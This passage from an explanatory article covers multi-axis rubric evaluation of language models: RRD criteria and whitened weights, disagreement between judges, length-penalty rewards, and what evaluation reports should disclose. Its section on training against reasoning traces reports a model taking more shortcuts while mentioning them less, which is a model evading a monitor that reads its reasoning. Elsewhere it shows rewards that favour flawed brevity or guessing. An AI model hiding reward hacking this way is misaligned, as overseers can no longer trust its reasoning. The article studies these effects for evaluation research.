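2. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate good from better, so the model writes two narrower ones.
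3. A filter removes criteria that favour responses from a weak model over those from a strong one. A second filter removes any criterion that contradicts an existing one or shares at least 70% of its meaning, as judged by a language model.
4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula sets the weights according to how the criteria correlate.

In the egg problem, four of the six responses meet the criterion "The total is £9". Two narrower criteria might be "Takes a dozen to be 12" and "Explains why three boxes are needed". Response (a) fails the first, and response (c) fails both.

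The mathematics behind RRD shows why overlap matters. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often the weighted criteria pick the worse of two responses. If m criteria are equally informative and their errors all correlate at ρ, the limit is the same as for

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent criteria. Three criteria with errors correlated at 0.95 are worth 1.03 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 20 criteria are worth 3.0 and 40 are worth 3.1, so doubling the length of the rubric achieves almost nothing.

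The weights come from "whitening", which transforms the scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance, weights those equally, and converts the result back into weights for the original criteria. The weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2) × **1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores and **1** is a column of ones. For the four invented scores, each logic score gets a weight of 22% and factuality gets 33%. The total then correlates at 0.93 with each logic score and 0.76 with factuality. Whitening therefore reduces the double counting but doesn't give logic and facts equal influence, which would require setting the weights by hand.

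The theory concerns correlated errors, but RRD estimates Σ from the scores themselves because it has no correct labels. Scores also correlate when good responses are good in several ways, and whitening treats this correlation as redundancy too.

### How much RRD helps

Shen and colleagues first tested whether the criteria helped GPT-4o choose the better of two responses. They used JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has about 10,200 pairs that people compared.

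| Criteria given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| RRD, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Whitening added 3.3 points on JudgeBench and 2.5 on PPE. The JudgeBench gain could be partly chance because it rests on only 350 pairs, while the PPE gain is less likely to be. Most of the improvement on JudgeBench came from better criteria, which depended heavily on the sample responses. When the samples came only from GPT-4o, RRD with whitened weights reached 62.3%, less than the simpler method achieved with samples from both models.

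Whitening also seemed to protect against adding too many criteria. When the researchers let the process continue until 20 rejections instead of 15, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights.

The published rubrics show that the filters miss many redundant or unsuitable criteria. One user asked how many apples are left if there are 10 today and someone ate one yesterday. All six initial criteria are about yesterday's apple not changing today's count, and all six survive filtering. RRD then adds a criterion for "a creative interpretation of the scenario", which is irrelevant to the arithmetic. Another user wanted a sales email that was as short as possible. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one has 30, including criteria for analogies, statistics and case studies, but no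 word limit. Two of the 30 cover the same topic, search-engine rankings.

The filter that favours the stronger model could also remove good criteria for efficiency if that model tends to write more. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity or caution, and recommend disabling or replacing it in those cases.

They also used the criteria as rewards for training two small models. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier kinds of rubric, but these percentages aren't a fair comparison because each method's reward comes from its own criteria. On BiGGen Bench, a separate test of general abilities, Qwen3-4B improved from 77.9 to 82.8; it would have reached 81.3 with equal weights. On difficult medical conversations, it improved from 55.9 to 61.7.

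### Criteria that models write for themselves

RRD relies on language models to write and apply criteria. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, do both. In its framework, GER-Eval, a model writes criteria for a task and then scores texts with them. The tasks were conversation, following instructions, and summarising news and biomedical articles.

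The models wrote five to eight criteria per task. Depending on the model and the prompt, 59% to 94% of the distinct criteria matched criteria written by people. Models usually applied their own criteria fairly consistently, with or without scored examples in the prompt.

Agreement between models depended on the task. When all five models applied Llama's criteria to conversations, their agreement on coherence was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. On biomedical summaries, it was 0.05 for coherence and 0.07 for accuracy, and it stayed below 0.2 for every criterion in both rubrics tested, Llama's and GPT-4o's. Siro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of shared specialist knowledge. That may be part of the reason, but agreement was just as low on clarity, which should depend less on such knowledge. If the summaries were all of similar quality, agreement would be low on every criterion.

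These are older models, and the texts weren't reasoning traces. Still, if judges agree so little, correlations between axes estimated from one judge, and weights based on them, may not apply to another. An evaluator who changes the judge should recalculate both.

Another option is to model the judges' shared errors directly. *From Many Voices to One* presents CARE, a statistical method that treats true quality as a latent factor and separates it from correlations between judges and from irrelevant features such as length. CARE reduced the error in combined scores by up to 25%.

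### What happens when an axis becomes a reward

Correlations are even less stable once a score is used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a formula assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Two scores may correlate before training because a capable model does well on both. But training can reinforce responses that raise one score without requiring more capability, and these may have been too rare to affect the original correlation.

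Length is the best-studied case. Shorter attempts at the same problem tend to be right more often, but rewarding brevity can still favour flawed reasoning. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common formula, in which a correct answer scores 1 − γ × length and a wrong answer scores 0. If γ is 0.01 per token, the good response to the egg problem has 23 tokens and scores 0.77. Response (d), which counts the boxes three times, scores 0.54, as intended. But (a), which treats a dozen as ten, has only 15 tokens and scores 0.85, so training would favour it over the good response.

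It also matters whether a length penalty applies to wrong answers. In one experiment, *To Think or Not to Think* used a reward that subtracts a response's length, as a share of the maximum, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose a careful attempt at a hard problem uses 80% of the maximum length and succeeds 60% of the time, while a guess uses 5% and succeeds 10% of the time. The careful attempt earns 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 on average and the guess earns 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the model learns to guess. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the careful attempt earns 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 and the guess earns 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. This may partly explain a finding cited in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) that training can be more stable when only correct answers are penalized for length.

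*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often makes models less accurate. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the training procedure causes this loss. They used a crude penalty that gives no reward to any response over a fixed length. At the start of training, nearly half of the problems earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, mostly because every attempt was too long, so the model learned nothing from them about correctness. Later, about 40% of the problems were so easy that every attempt succeeded, which pushed the model towards responses that were too short.

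Their main remedies were to discard both kinds of problem, to compare rewards across a whole batch instead of within each problem, and to let training reinforce rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 then wrote over 70% less without losing accuracy. With a smaller training set, though, its output fell by 55% and accuracy dropped on some tasks.

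Length penalties can raise accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with penalties of different strengths but otherwise matched settings. Accuracy was often highest at an intermediate response length. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, one model scored 24.7% with a penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per response, and 19.5% without one, using more than 12,000. The 24.7% is the best of several settings on a small test, so the true gain is probably smaller. Another model did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better.

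They also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. Its accuracy kept rising as responses got longer, even when the accuracy of single answers did not, because the other answers became more scattered. A long-winded model may therefore be worse for a user who asks once but better for one who asks many times and takes the most common answer.

The results from Liu and Nohara and their colleagues cover accuracy and length, not the soundness of the steps. A model that had learned to write (a) would count as an improvement on both.

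### Training on what a model writes in its reasoning

The reasoning trace can also change without the behaviour improving. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* described a small training run, separate from Google's production models, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

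The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it overstates how many shortcuts went from open to silent. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80.

At the start, a grader could have found most shortcuts by reading the reasoning, and might have dropped a separate check of the solutions as redundant. By the end, the model seemed from its reasoning to be taking far fewer shortcuts, but it was probably taking more.

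This was one small run, but it gives another reason to keep a correlated axis. A score that adds almost nothing to an evaluation can still show when training has raised another score without improving the quality that other score is meant to measure. The correlated score works best for this if it is kept out of the reward.

### What a multi-axis report should disclose

Readers can judge a set of scores, and any total based on them, only if the report includes:

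- the full rubric, including any fault that can lower more than one score and any formula that uses one score to calculate another;
- the grader and its version, whether it scored the axes together, and whether it saw the correct answer;
- the spread of scores on each axis and the share of very low ones, as well as the average;
- the correlations between axes, the reliability of each score, and whether the data points are responses or models;
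- the number of missing scores and the reason for them;
- the weights in any total, how the evaluators chose them, and how strongly the total correlates with each axis;
- which scores, if any, developers used to train or select the models.
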